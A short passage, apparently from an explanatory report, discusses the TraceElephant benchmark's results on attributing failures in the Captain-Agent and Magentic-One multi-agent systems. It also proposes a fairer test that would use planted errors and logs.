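TraceElephant comes closest to comparing routing methods, because Captain-Agent and Magentic-One both worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests for general assistants. The agent that searched traces did equally well on both systems, naming the right agent in about 67 percent of cases and the right step in about 31 percent. But both systems have a controller, so the results only compare Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, with Magentic-One, which has a fixed team.

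A fair test of the three designs could also measure attribution. Researchers could ask the same people to find a planted error, first with identical logs and then with the extra records each design normally keeps.
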